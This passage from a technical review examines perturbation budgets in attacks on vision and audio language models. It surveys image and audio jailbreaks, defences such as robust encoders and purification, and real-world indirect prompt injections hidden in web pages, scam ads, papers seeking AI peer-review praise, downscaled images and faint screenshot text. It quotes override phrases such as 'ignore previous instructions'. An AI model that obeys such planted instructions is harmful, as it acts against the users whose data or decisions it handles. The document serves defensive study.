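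The text-matching program counted almost any change in wording. For Qwen2-VL-2B, it detected a change in every reply, while the language model found a substantial change in only 56%. Random noise of the same strength might also change some wording, so comparing the attack with it would help show how much of the disruption is due to the attack's design.

The few attacks that succeeded in planting a phrase mostly used pictures whose contents resembled it. In one, the model read a screenshot of computer code as a web page and included the attacker's address. In another, the attacker wanted the model to request the user's card number, but it instead described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. When the researchers uploaded the altered code screenshot to GPT-4o, it mentioned distortion, read the original code correctly and did not repeat the address. This was a single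 trial, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general.

Schlarmann and Hein planted phrases with only a sixteenth of the 16/255 budget, so the low rate of planted phrases doesn't mean that 16/255 is too small. However, they computed the change for each picture directly on the target model. The *VisInject* attack first creates a separate picture that encodes the phrase, then uses a ready-made network to turn it into noise for ordinary photographs. *VisInject* suggests that this second step loses the exact words. The M-Attack-V2 results fall between these two cases because the attacker chooses what the model will describe but not the words it will use.

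The same 16/255 test can make a model look almost defenceless or almost immune, depending on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to stop the model from reading a document may only need to disrupt its output, but one who wants the user to follow a link needs the model to output that link.

### Separate budgets for sound and text

A model that accepts several kinds of input can withstand an attack on each one separately but fail when someone attacks them together. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) tested this in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* with an attack they call JAMA. It adds a string of text to a harmful request and faint noise to an accompanying recording, and adjusts the two together to make the model begin its reply by agreeing.

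The researchers had full access to four open models. They computed each attack on eight harmful requests from AdvBench and tested it on 480 others, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The recordings contained an audiobook, telephone conversations or music. The noise could change each value by at most 0.001. If the values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, and the speech has a root-mean-square value of 0.1, that limit guarantees an SNR of at least 40 dB.

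Attacks through text alone, with 16 added tokens, produced harmful replies to 59% of requests with Qwen2.5 Omni and 90.9% with Qwen2 Audio. Gemma 3N seemed much safer, as the attack succeeded on 3.0% of requests even when it could add 64 tokens. Attacks through sound alone were generally weaker than those through text, and they also had little effect on Gemma.

Attacking both inputs together raised success by a factor of between 1.5 and 20, though a twentyfold increase is possible only if the original rate was 5% or less. The combined attack also changed the result for Gemma, which had resisted both separate attacks. Krishnan and colleagues could jailbreak it when they combined the text with longer stretches of altered music. With the other recordings, Gemma remained much harder to break.

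Testing text and sound separately misses most of the attacks available to someone who controls both inputs. Let A(N, ε) be the success rate of the best attack that adds up to N tokens and changes the sound by at most ε. The separate tests estimate A(N, 0) and A(0, ε), but this attacker can reach A(N, ε), which is at least as high as either. If each separate attack worked on 3% of requests and their successes were independent, trying one after the other would work on about 6%. A joint attack can do much better, because two changes that are each too weak alone may succeed together when they push the model in the same direction.

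The limit of 0.001 also does not account for the length of the recording. Longer recordings generally made the attack more successful, so two tests with the same ε can allow attacks with quite different success rates. A useful report would state the number of tokens, ε and the length of the recording.

Pictures have the same problem. *Align is not Enough* (2025) combines an altered picture with added text and argues that attacking only one doesn't thoroughly test a model that accepts both. The combination is most realistic for a malicious user, who controls everything sent to the model. A third party who plants a recording usually can't also add text to the user's question. But a malicious user has no reason to keep the noise faint, so the small sound budget in the JAMA experiments makes the result more striking but isn't a limit this attacker would have to meet.

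Joint tests take more computation because the search must reprocess the sound for every candidate text. Krishnan and colleagues also tried choosing the text first and then altering the sound to go with it. This took between a sixth and a quarter of the time but succeeded about ten percentage points less often on average. With long added text and long recordings, the two methods succeeded about equally often.

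## Defences built for one budget and tested against another

Developers also choose perturbation budgets when they build defences. The two best-studied defences against altered pictures are adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, and certified robustness, in which a proof shows that small changes can't alter the model's answer. Both require the developer to set a maximum change, and neither guarantees protection against larger changes, which an attacker is free to make.

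### Training on attacked pictures

Redgrave and Czajka follow earlier work in describing adversarial training as a min-max problem, a minimum taken over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the parameters of the model f. L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change δ within the budget, and in the outer minimum the developer adjusts θ to make that damage as small as possible.

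In practice, a program alternates between the two. It runs a short attack on each batch of pictures, usually PGD, which nudges every value in the direction that increases the error and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε. It then updates the model using the attacked pictures. A short attack won't always find the worst change, so a model trained this way can still fail within its own budget. The formula doesn't cover changes larger than ε. The model may resist some of them anyway, but we have to test it to find out how many.

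### Proofs that stop at a radius

The certificates described earlier replace the search for an attack with a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r$$

The radius r usually differs from one input to the next. Beyond it, the label might change or might not.

One common method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. A program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. The program must estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

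With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. The 8/255 grain on a 224×224 picture, described in the first section, had an L2 norm of 12.2, which is 21 times as large. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture, the certificate covers a change to each colour value of less than half the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. It also covers a change of 148 levels to a single colour value, but such a change would rarely help an attacker.

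In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that adversarial training or certificates would protect aligned models from jailbreak pictures. These defences required too much computation for models of that size. Most are also designed for a fixed set of labels, whereas a chatbot can write anything. Finally, a jailbreak picture need not be imperceptible, so the small limits that the defences are designed for "no longer apply". Researchers have since avoided much of the computation by retraining only the vision encoder. More computing power can't remove the last objection, because that objection is about what the attacker needs.

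### What a budget costs on ordinary pictures

Redgrave and Czajka, whose survey of viewers appears above, mainly wanted to make adversarial training use fewer resources. They trained classifiers to distinguish 200 bird species, using a limit of 8/255 for all the adversarial methods, and tested them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a ResNet50 network labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

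| Training method | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Mildest changes that cause an error (FAT) | 53.2 | 44.0 | 35.3 | 20.9 | 5.6 |
| Smaller changes to unimportant areas (PART) | 46.7 | 38.0 | 30.1 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| No changes to important areas, marked by people (SIP-AT) | 52.3 | 42.7 | 33.7 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
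| No changes to important areas, marked by a program (SIP-AT) | 57.2 | 44.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

The ordinary network fails almost completely at 1/255, a change people nearly always miss. Standard adversarial training raises its accuracy there to 27.8% but more than halves its accuracy on clean pictures. The trained network gets only 4.6% of pictures right at 8/255, the limit the training was meant for.

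The loss depends on the training method and the task as well as the budget. With the same 8/255 limit, FAT kept 53.2% accuracy on clean pictures and did better than standard training under every attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, standard training lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 74.4% for a small network and from 93.6% to 83.9% for a larger one. The larger network still got 45.5% right at 8/255.

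The best method depends on the budget used for testing. The version of SIP-AT in which a program marks the important areas ties with FAT at 1/255 but does worse than standard training at 8/255. SIP-AT is Redgrave and Czajka's own method, so their emphasis on small changes favours it.

Goodfellow's question of how common attacks must be before a defence is worth having can be answered for this table. If a defence loses a points of accuracy on clean pictures and gains b points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked pictures, q, satisfies

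$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With standard training and attacks at 1/255, a is 39.1 and b is 27.6, so attackers would have to supply at least 59% of the pictures. For attacks at 8/255, the minimum rises to 89%. With FAT, the minimum is 32% at 1/255 and 79% at 8/255.

These percentages apply to bird classifiers and can't be transferred to a chatbot. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but following an attacker's instructions can do far more harm than misidentifying a bird, so a defence for an aligned model might be worthwhile even if attacks are rare. The basic trade-off does carry over, since a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and helps only when someone attacks. Comparisons between defences for aligned models will probably also depend on the test budget.

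### Replacing a chatbot's vision encoder

Many vision-language models use CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million pictures with captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained this encoder to resist attacks and put it back into existing chatbots without changing anything else. Their method, FARE, minimises the following quantity over a collection of pictures:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

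φ is the new encoder and φ_Org is the original one. The new encoder's output for an attacked picture z should stay close to the original encoder's output for the clean picture x. Because the outputs for clean pictures also stay close, the language model can still use them. The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP originally needed.

The researchers made one version at 2/255 and another at 4/255, then attacked the chatbot LLaVA with full access to it. They used one attack to try to ruin its captions and another to try to plant one of six texts, such as a false warning about vaccines, in its replies to 25 pictures. The caption scores below use CIDEr, which compares captions with ones that people wrote; higher is better.

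| Encoder | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, attack at 4/255 | Text planted at 2/255 | Text planted at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100% | 100% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 0% | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0% | 0% |

The chatbot loses much less performance on unattacked images than the bird classifiers did, and the defence protects strikingly well against planted text. The version trained at 2/255 even held up well at 4/255. But the captions still got much worse under attack, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the chatbot can do so.

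Schlarmann and colleagues say that the robust encoder prevents third parties from carrying out stealthy attacks on users. Their results support this for planted text at up to 4/255. They consider changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think an attentive user could notice 4/255. However, people in some of the surveys described earlier missed most changes of 8/255, which is outside the range Schlarmann and colleagues tested.

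The choice of training budget also depends on what the attacker can access. Schlarmann and colleagues generated adversarial images on LLaVA with the original encoder and tested them on the robust versions. The attack at 4/255 had almost no effect, and the version trained at 2/255 gave the best captions under it. A developer who expects only transfer attacks of this kind may therefore not need the larger training budget.

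### Attacks at twice the training budget

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) extended the test of planted text to 8/255, with three texts and 25 pictures. The attack succeeded in 9 of 75 attempts against FARE trained at 4/255. It never succeeded against a much larger encoder, with about a billion parameters, that was also trained at 4/255.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe the same kind of attack on FARE at 8/255 as largely successful in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. That is hard to reconcile with 9 out of 75, though they had retrained FARE for larger images, which may explain some of the difference. The two papers share several result tables, so they are not independent tests.

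Malik and colleagues also compared two attacks meant to ruin captions. The standard attack uses a single correct caption to guide the search. The stronger one uses several, then attacks the most resistant photographs again at higher numerical precision. The table gives average caption scores for two sets of photographs.

| Vision encoder | No attack | Standard attack, 4/255 | Standard attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
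|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on attacked web pictures | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the chatbot | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

For FARE, doubling the budget lowered the score by 16 points, and switching to the stronger attack at the same budget lowered it by another 26. A report that a defence "holds at 8/255" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the attack.

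The last row adds a second round of adversarial training, at 4/255, for the parts of the chatbot that process the encoder's output. This helped only because the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered the score on clean pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero.

Adding a robust encoder to a chatbot that keeps its ordinary one doesn't help much. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the large robust encoder scored 93.2 on one set of photographs under the standard attack at 4/255. The score fell to 18.1 when it was combined with ordinary CLIP, apparently because the attack could work through the weaker encoder.

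### Jailbreak pictures far outside the budget

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack on LLaVA with encoders trained at 4/255. TeCoA is an older method that trains CLIP to match attacked pictures with the names of their categories. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Limit on the picture | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12 | 14 | 13 |
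| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Against the robust encoders, the attack barely outperformed an unaltered picture at four and eight times the training budget of 4/255. It began to work at sixteen times the budget. The defence evidently doesn't collapse as soon as an attacker exceeds the training budget, though the training doesn't guarantee this.

The result may also reflect a weak attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. The robust encoders didn't stop the 13 or 14 requests that succeeded with an ordinary picture, because changing the encoder doesn't teach the language model to refuse.

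*Robust-LLaVA* raised the limit on pixel changes to 128/255, half the full range. At that limit an attacker can turn any photograph plain grey, leaving nothing of the original. Out of about 1,200 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, 503 succeeded with the original CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with the best of the larger encoders. The main comparison doesn't include an unaltered picture, so it's unclear how many of the toxic replies the attack caused.

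### Written instructions, patches and bad weather

An attacker can also put visible words into a picture. *Robust-LLaVA* tested the HADES attack, which moves the harmful part of a request into written text within an image and adds a harmful illustration. The table compares HADES's success rate on 600 requests with how well LLaVA, using each encoder, answers questions about text in ordinary pictures. All the robust encoders had a training budget of 4/255.

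| Encoder | Correct answers about written text | HADES success |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| FARE | 33.4% | 55.9% |
| Sim-CLIP, a similar method | 24.9% | 55.8% |
| *Robust-LLaVA*, larger encoder | 24.3% | 48.1% |
| *Robust-LLaVA*, smaller encoder | 25.1% | 45.4% |

FARE cut the success rate of planted text at 4/255 from 100% to zero, but it reduced the success rate of HADES by only about six percentage points. Nearly half of the HADES attacks still succeeded against the best encoder.

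Even this improvement may come partly from poorer reading. All four robust encoders made LLaVA worse at answering questions about text, and a chatbot that can't read the words in a picture can't follow them. Poorer reading can't explain all of the improvement, because LLaVA reads about as badly with Sim-CLIP as with the *Robust-LLaVA* encoders, but Sim-CLIP gives less protection.

*Dyslexify* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. It finds the parts of CLIP that pass on information about written text and switches them off. This improved accuracy by up to 22% on pictures with misleading words added, and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures. The defence suits systems that don't need to read, such as the skin-lesion classifier it was tried on, but would be a poor choice for a chatbot that people use to read documents.

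The main experiments in these papers limit perturbations to 4/255, which excludes any patch that people would easily see, such as the white square described in the first section. Robustness at that limit is therefore no evidence of protection against such patches.

Resistance to computed noise doesn't carry over to natural difficulties either. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the scores of FARE and Sim-CLIP fell by more than 50% on pictures with snow, frost, fog, blur or random noise, and ordinary CLIP did best on every kind of corruption. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust CLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with naturally difficult pictures.

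### Cleaning the picture first

A developer can also try to remove the attack from the picture without changing the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, a purification method that adds random noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to restore it. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's pattern so that the generator restores only the ordinary content. The table shows the results of adding purification to the test described earlier, in which MiniGPT-4 wrote toxic text for 34.8% of prompts with an unaltered picture.

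| Limit on the attack | No purification | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels work well, which is true for the attacks at 64/255 and without a limit. The picture with the smallest change, at 16/255, was the hardest to clean, and two of the three noise levels left at least 70% of the attack's effect in place. Each row reports results for a single adversarial picture, so the pattern could be specific to these four.

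An attacker allowed 64/255 can also use the image made at 16/255, which still produced toxic text 49.8% of the time after the lightest purification. The true risk at 64/255 is therefore at least that high, although a test at 64/255 alone would have made this purification look completely effective.

Qi and colleagues computed their images without taking purification into account, and they warn that an attacker who did so might defeat it. They also point out that purification can't protect a model that attackers run on their own computers, because the attackers can leave it out.

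Malik and colleagues tried a simpler defence in 2026, adding random noise to each picture before ordinary LLaVA processed it. Their attacker knew that noise would be added but not its exact values. The noise raised LLaVA's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. They don't expect the defence to hold against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system, and they recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

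### Attackers who know the defence

Defences for text have failed even more badly against attacks designed to beat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and broke all of them fully or substantially. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

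The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose methods run with little computing power. A fixed list works like a very tight budget, since only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs count as possible attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and didn't limit the computation. In their view, a defence that fails after a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary processors shouldn't count as secure.

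The success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested each one on its original benchmark where they could. Even these attacks don't measure the worst case. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public contest collectively succeeded every time.

Some of the broken defences had trained models on collections of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in research on images, only training that searches for new attacks as the model learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. FARE does this search for image changes of up to 4/255. Nobody has a comparable definition of the attacks to search over for text jailbreaks, so developers can't yet write down the inner maximum of the min-max problem that this training tries to solve.

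## What attackers of deployed systems do

People who attack deployed AI systems mostly use words, and they often hide those words from human readers. Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 include instructions planted in web pages, academic papers and pictures. Some come from people with something to gain, such as scammers. Others are demonstrations by security researchers, who attack a real product to expose a weakness. Laboratory work, such as the transfer attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 described earlier, measures how often an attack succeeds but has no victim.

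### Instructions planted in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made up about half of its October 2025 edition. After reviewing the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387.

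| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect the site's content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

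An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Site operators planted 78% of the instructions, and the most common target was web scrapers. Many of these operators would probably say they were defending their sites. Attempts to steal information were very rare.

About 70% of the instructions were in places a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends before the page. The other 4,608 were in the part of the page that a browser displays. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they judged 2,703 of the instructions hidden and 236 visible. They couldn't check the remaining 1,669, mostly because the text was no longer there. They report that about 5% of the 4,608 were visible, but the share is 8% if the unchecked cases are left out.

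Their definition of "hidden" is broad. The most common method, with 2,397 cases, was text in a colour close to its background. The researchers measured this with the contrast ratio used in web accessibility guidelines:

$$\text{contrast} = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1 for identical colours and 21 for black on white. Khodayari and colleagues counted anything below 4.5 as hidden, but medium-grey text on white has a ratio of about 4.48, and most people can read it easily. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text that a reader would reach by scrolling. The share of displayed text that people couldn't see is therefore probably lower than these figures.

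The instructions seldom worked. The researchers chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the model received only the page's text and between 0.2% and 1.1% when it also received information about the page's structure. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the structure reveals that the text is hidden. If so, hiding an instruction from people can make it easier for a model to recognise as suspicious. However, some of the rates were low because many pages in the longer formats were too long for the models to process.

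Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to guide or deter AI systems. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and one was evidently the site author's own experiment. The number of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many there were, so the increase could be only a few cases.

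### Scams aimed at AI systems

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents cases with clearer criminal intent. In December 2025, the group reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 planted instructions, apparently meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

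The scammer had to keep the instructions out of sight so that the page would look convincing to shoppers. The methods included zero-size text, off-screen text, invisible characters and lookalike letters. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed advertisement checker, so the page is evidence only of a malicious attempt.

Other scammers did not hide their instructions. A site impersonating a betting company put an instruction to recommend it in its footer, where any visitor could read it. In Unit 42's records, 37.8% of the planted instructions were in plain, visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 1.5% of all the instructions in their study as visible. The two samples are very different because Unit 42 used its own security monitoring and looked mainly for malicious pages. Unit 42 also counted text as visible based on how the page's author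 had placed it, even if few visitors would read that far down.

### Hidden requests for a good review

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to try to influence AI reviewers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions such as "give a positive review only" in white or tiny text. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) counts 18 such papers and treats the practice as research misconduct. One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were using AI against the rules.

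That defence is weak, because one can test for AI use without asking for praise. The organisers of the 40th NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hid instructions telling AI systems to include telltale phrases in reviews, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The method caught reviewers who used AI, but some scientists complained that it eroded trust.

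A pixel budget can't describe this kind of concealment, as white text on a white page shows. The rendered page is identical with or without the text, so the change is zero under every norm and fits within even the strictest budget. But a program that extracts the words receives an extra sentence, which is a large change when measured in characters. A human reviewer can't see the sentence but could find it by selecting the text with a mouse.

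### Pictures that change before the model sees them

The documented case closest to an image perturbation is a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk. Many AI products automatically shrink large images before passing them to the model. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, website and API, on Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, which Google does not make.

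In one demonstration, a user uploaded a picture to the command-line tool, which then sent data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address. The user saw no preview of the smaller version of the picture. The attack also relied on a setting that let the tool use a connected service without asking for permission.

A budget can describe part of this concealment, because the user sees the altered picture at full size. But the result depends on which copy the researcher measures. Suppose a program shrinks a picture by keeping one pixel from every block of k × k. An attacker then only has to alter the pixels that the program keeps, so the root-mean-square (RMS) changes in the two copies are related by

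$$\mathrm{RMS}_{\text{upload}} = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}_{\text{model}}}{k}$$

With k = 4, a change of 64 levels throughout the model's copy is only 16 levels when averaged over the upload, although the L∞ norm is 64 levels in both. The exact figures vary because many real programs blend neighbouring pixels, but averaging over a large picture can make a major change to the model's copy look small.

An L∞ limit of 16/255 would exclude this example, even if nobody noticed the scattered pixels in a dark part of the picture. The summary of a Black Hat talk about the attack, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), calls the changes "invisible pixel perturbations". Trail of Bits publishes sample pictures but no test of whether viewers notice the changes. It advises companies to avoid shrinking pictures, show users what the model receives, and ask for confirmation before sensitive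 actions, none of which depends on how visible the changes are.

### Faint text in screenshots and instructions in email

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can answer questions about a screenshot and act on the user's behalf. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) showed that the assistant would follow instructions written in faint blue on a yellow background. The user who takes the screenshot could notice the text, but the low contrast makes that unlikely.

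A contrast ratio describes this concealment better than a norm does. Blue contributes about 7% of a screen's brightness and green about 72%, so changing only a pixel's blue value is usually much harder to see than changing its green value by the same amount. Both changes have the same L∞ and L2 norms. The researchers do not publish the colours they used, so readers can't calculate the size of the change.

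They also attacked Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant, using fully visible text. The user only had to ask the assistant to open the page, and Fellou sent the page's contents to its language model. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, so hiding the text would have made this attack harder.

Email gives attackers a way to reach a model without waiting for someone to visit a page. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack through a user's data may need no input from the user. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe EchoLeak as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Trail of Bits tested Comet and found four ways to make its assistant reveal private Gmail data, using fake security checks, fake system instructions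 and fake user requests. These attacks depend on what the model takes to be a legitimate instruction, regardless of how visible the text is.

### Whether real attackers use computed noise

The attacks that perturbation budgets were designed for usually rely on gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in each input value. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use much simpler methods. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

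They also obtained data from a security company whose software looks for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. The software was unsure about thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers reported 9,000 in their slides, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later reported 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the software's training data. The researchers identified 100 pages as evasive. The people who made these had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

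These attackers did have a human audience, because a phishing page has to convince its victim. But victims would not compare the page with the original pixel by pixel, and the attackers evidently expected them to accept a blurred or cropped image.

Attackers may choose simple methods to save time and effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting only queries would leave out the time people spent, which matters as much to criminals as to companies.

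Research papers seldom measure such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none accounted for human effort.

Practitioners seem to have reached similar conclusions. The project grew out of a 2022 seminar that opened with the results of a large survey of machine learning practitioners. Several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess", and practitioners apparently did not see the large body of research on adversarial attacks as a sign of a serious problem. These were informal remarks at one meeting, so they don't establish that the practitioners who held these views were right. In their slides, the researchers answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

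The evidence also predates most attacks on aligned models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a network security paper, still says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It cites Apruzzese for this, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

None of these sources documents a confirmed malicious use of norm-bounded noise against a deployed aligned model. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because Google and Khodayari et al. searched for telltale phrases in text, which can't reveal noise in an image.

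Laboratory results for M-Attack-V2 show that such attacks are technically possible, but research papers may overstate what an outsider can do. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial image classifiers over the internet. They concluded that methods with published success rates above 95% worked less well against these classifiers, partly because earlier researchers had made mistakes in their tests. Even when an attack works reliably, an attacker could instead type an instruction in faint letters, which requires neither a substitute model nor much computation.

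### How NIST describes an attacker

NIST (2025) gives organisations a common vocabulary for these threats in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs the model receives after training, or the source code, and may also be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", concerns whether the attacker can change the labels on training examples.

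NIST mentions perceptibility, along with the size of the change, as a constraint that researchers often place on the search for an adversarial example. Its list of attacker capabilities does not include the ability to stay unnoticed. This supports keeping what an attacker can do separate from what the attacker needs to hide.

NIST separately classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. It calls black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, the most practical. According to the OECD, the part of NIST's taxonomy on generative AI also covers prompt injection, misuse and the security of AI agents.

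Some attackers in the taxonomy's real cases had little need to hide. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including people wearing masks and people submitting deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors said that a man used wigs to pass the same company's face recognition checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers only had to pass an automated check, and some of their disguises would probably have failed if a person had been watching the camera.

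### Who could have noticed

The cases differ most in what a person could have seen. None involves sound, so a signal-to-noise limit would not apply to any of them.

| Case | Type | Who could have noticed | What was hidden from them | Does a norm describe the concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in page code or server headers | Mostly deterrence and disruption | Someone inspecting the code or network traffic | The whole instruction | No, the displayed page is unchanged |
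| Advertisement for "military glasses" | Malicious | Shoppers and human reviewers | The instructions to approve it | No |
| Fake betting site | Malicious | Anyone who read the footer | Nothing | No |
| Papers asking for good reviews | Attempted manipulation | Reviewers and readers | White or tiny text | No |
| Pictures that change when shrunk | Demonstration | The user who uploads the picture | The copy that the model receives | Partly, if measured on the upload |
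| Faint text in Comet | Demonstration | The user who takes the screenshot | The words, through low contrast | Partly, but contrast is a better measure |
| Visible text in Fellou | Demonstration | The user, once the page opens | Nothing | No |
| Noise from M-Attack-V2 | Laboratory | Participants in the user study | The altered pixels | Yes, because the test imposes one |

Agents make the first situation more common. In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib give the example of a user who asks a browser to book a flight to London, and the browser reads pages and completes the transaction itself. If the user looks only at the booking, the attacker's instructions on those pages don't have to be invisible. The attacker has more reason to worry that the user will notice something odd in the agent's final message or a strange charge on a credit card.

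A picture on social media is at the other extreme, because thousands of people may see it. If each viewer independently has a chance D of flagging the picture, the chance that at least one of n viewers does so is

$$P_{\text{flag}} = 1-(1-D)^n$$

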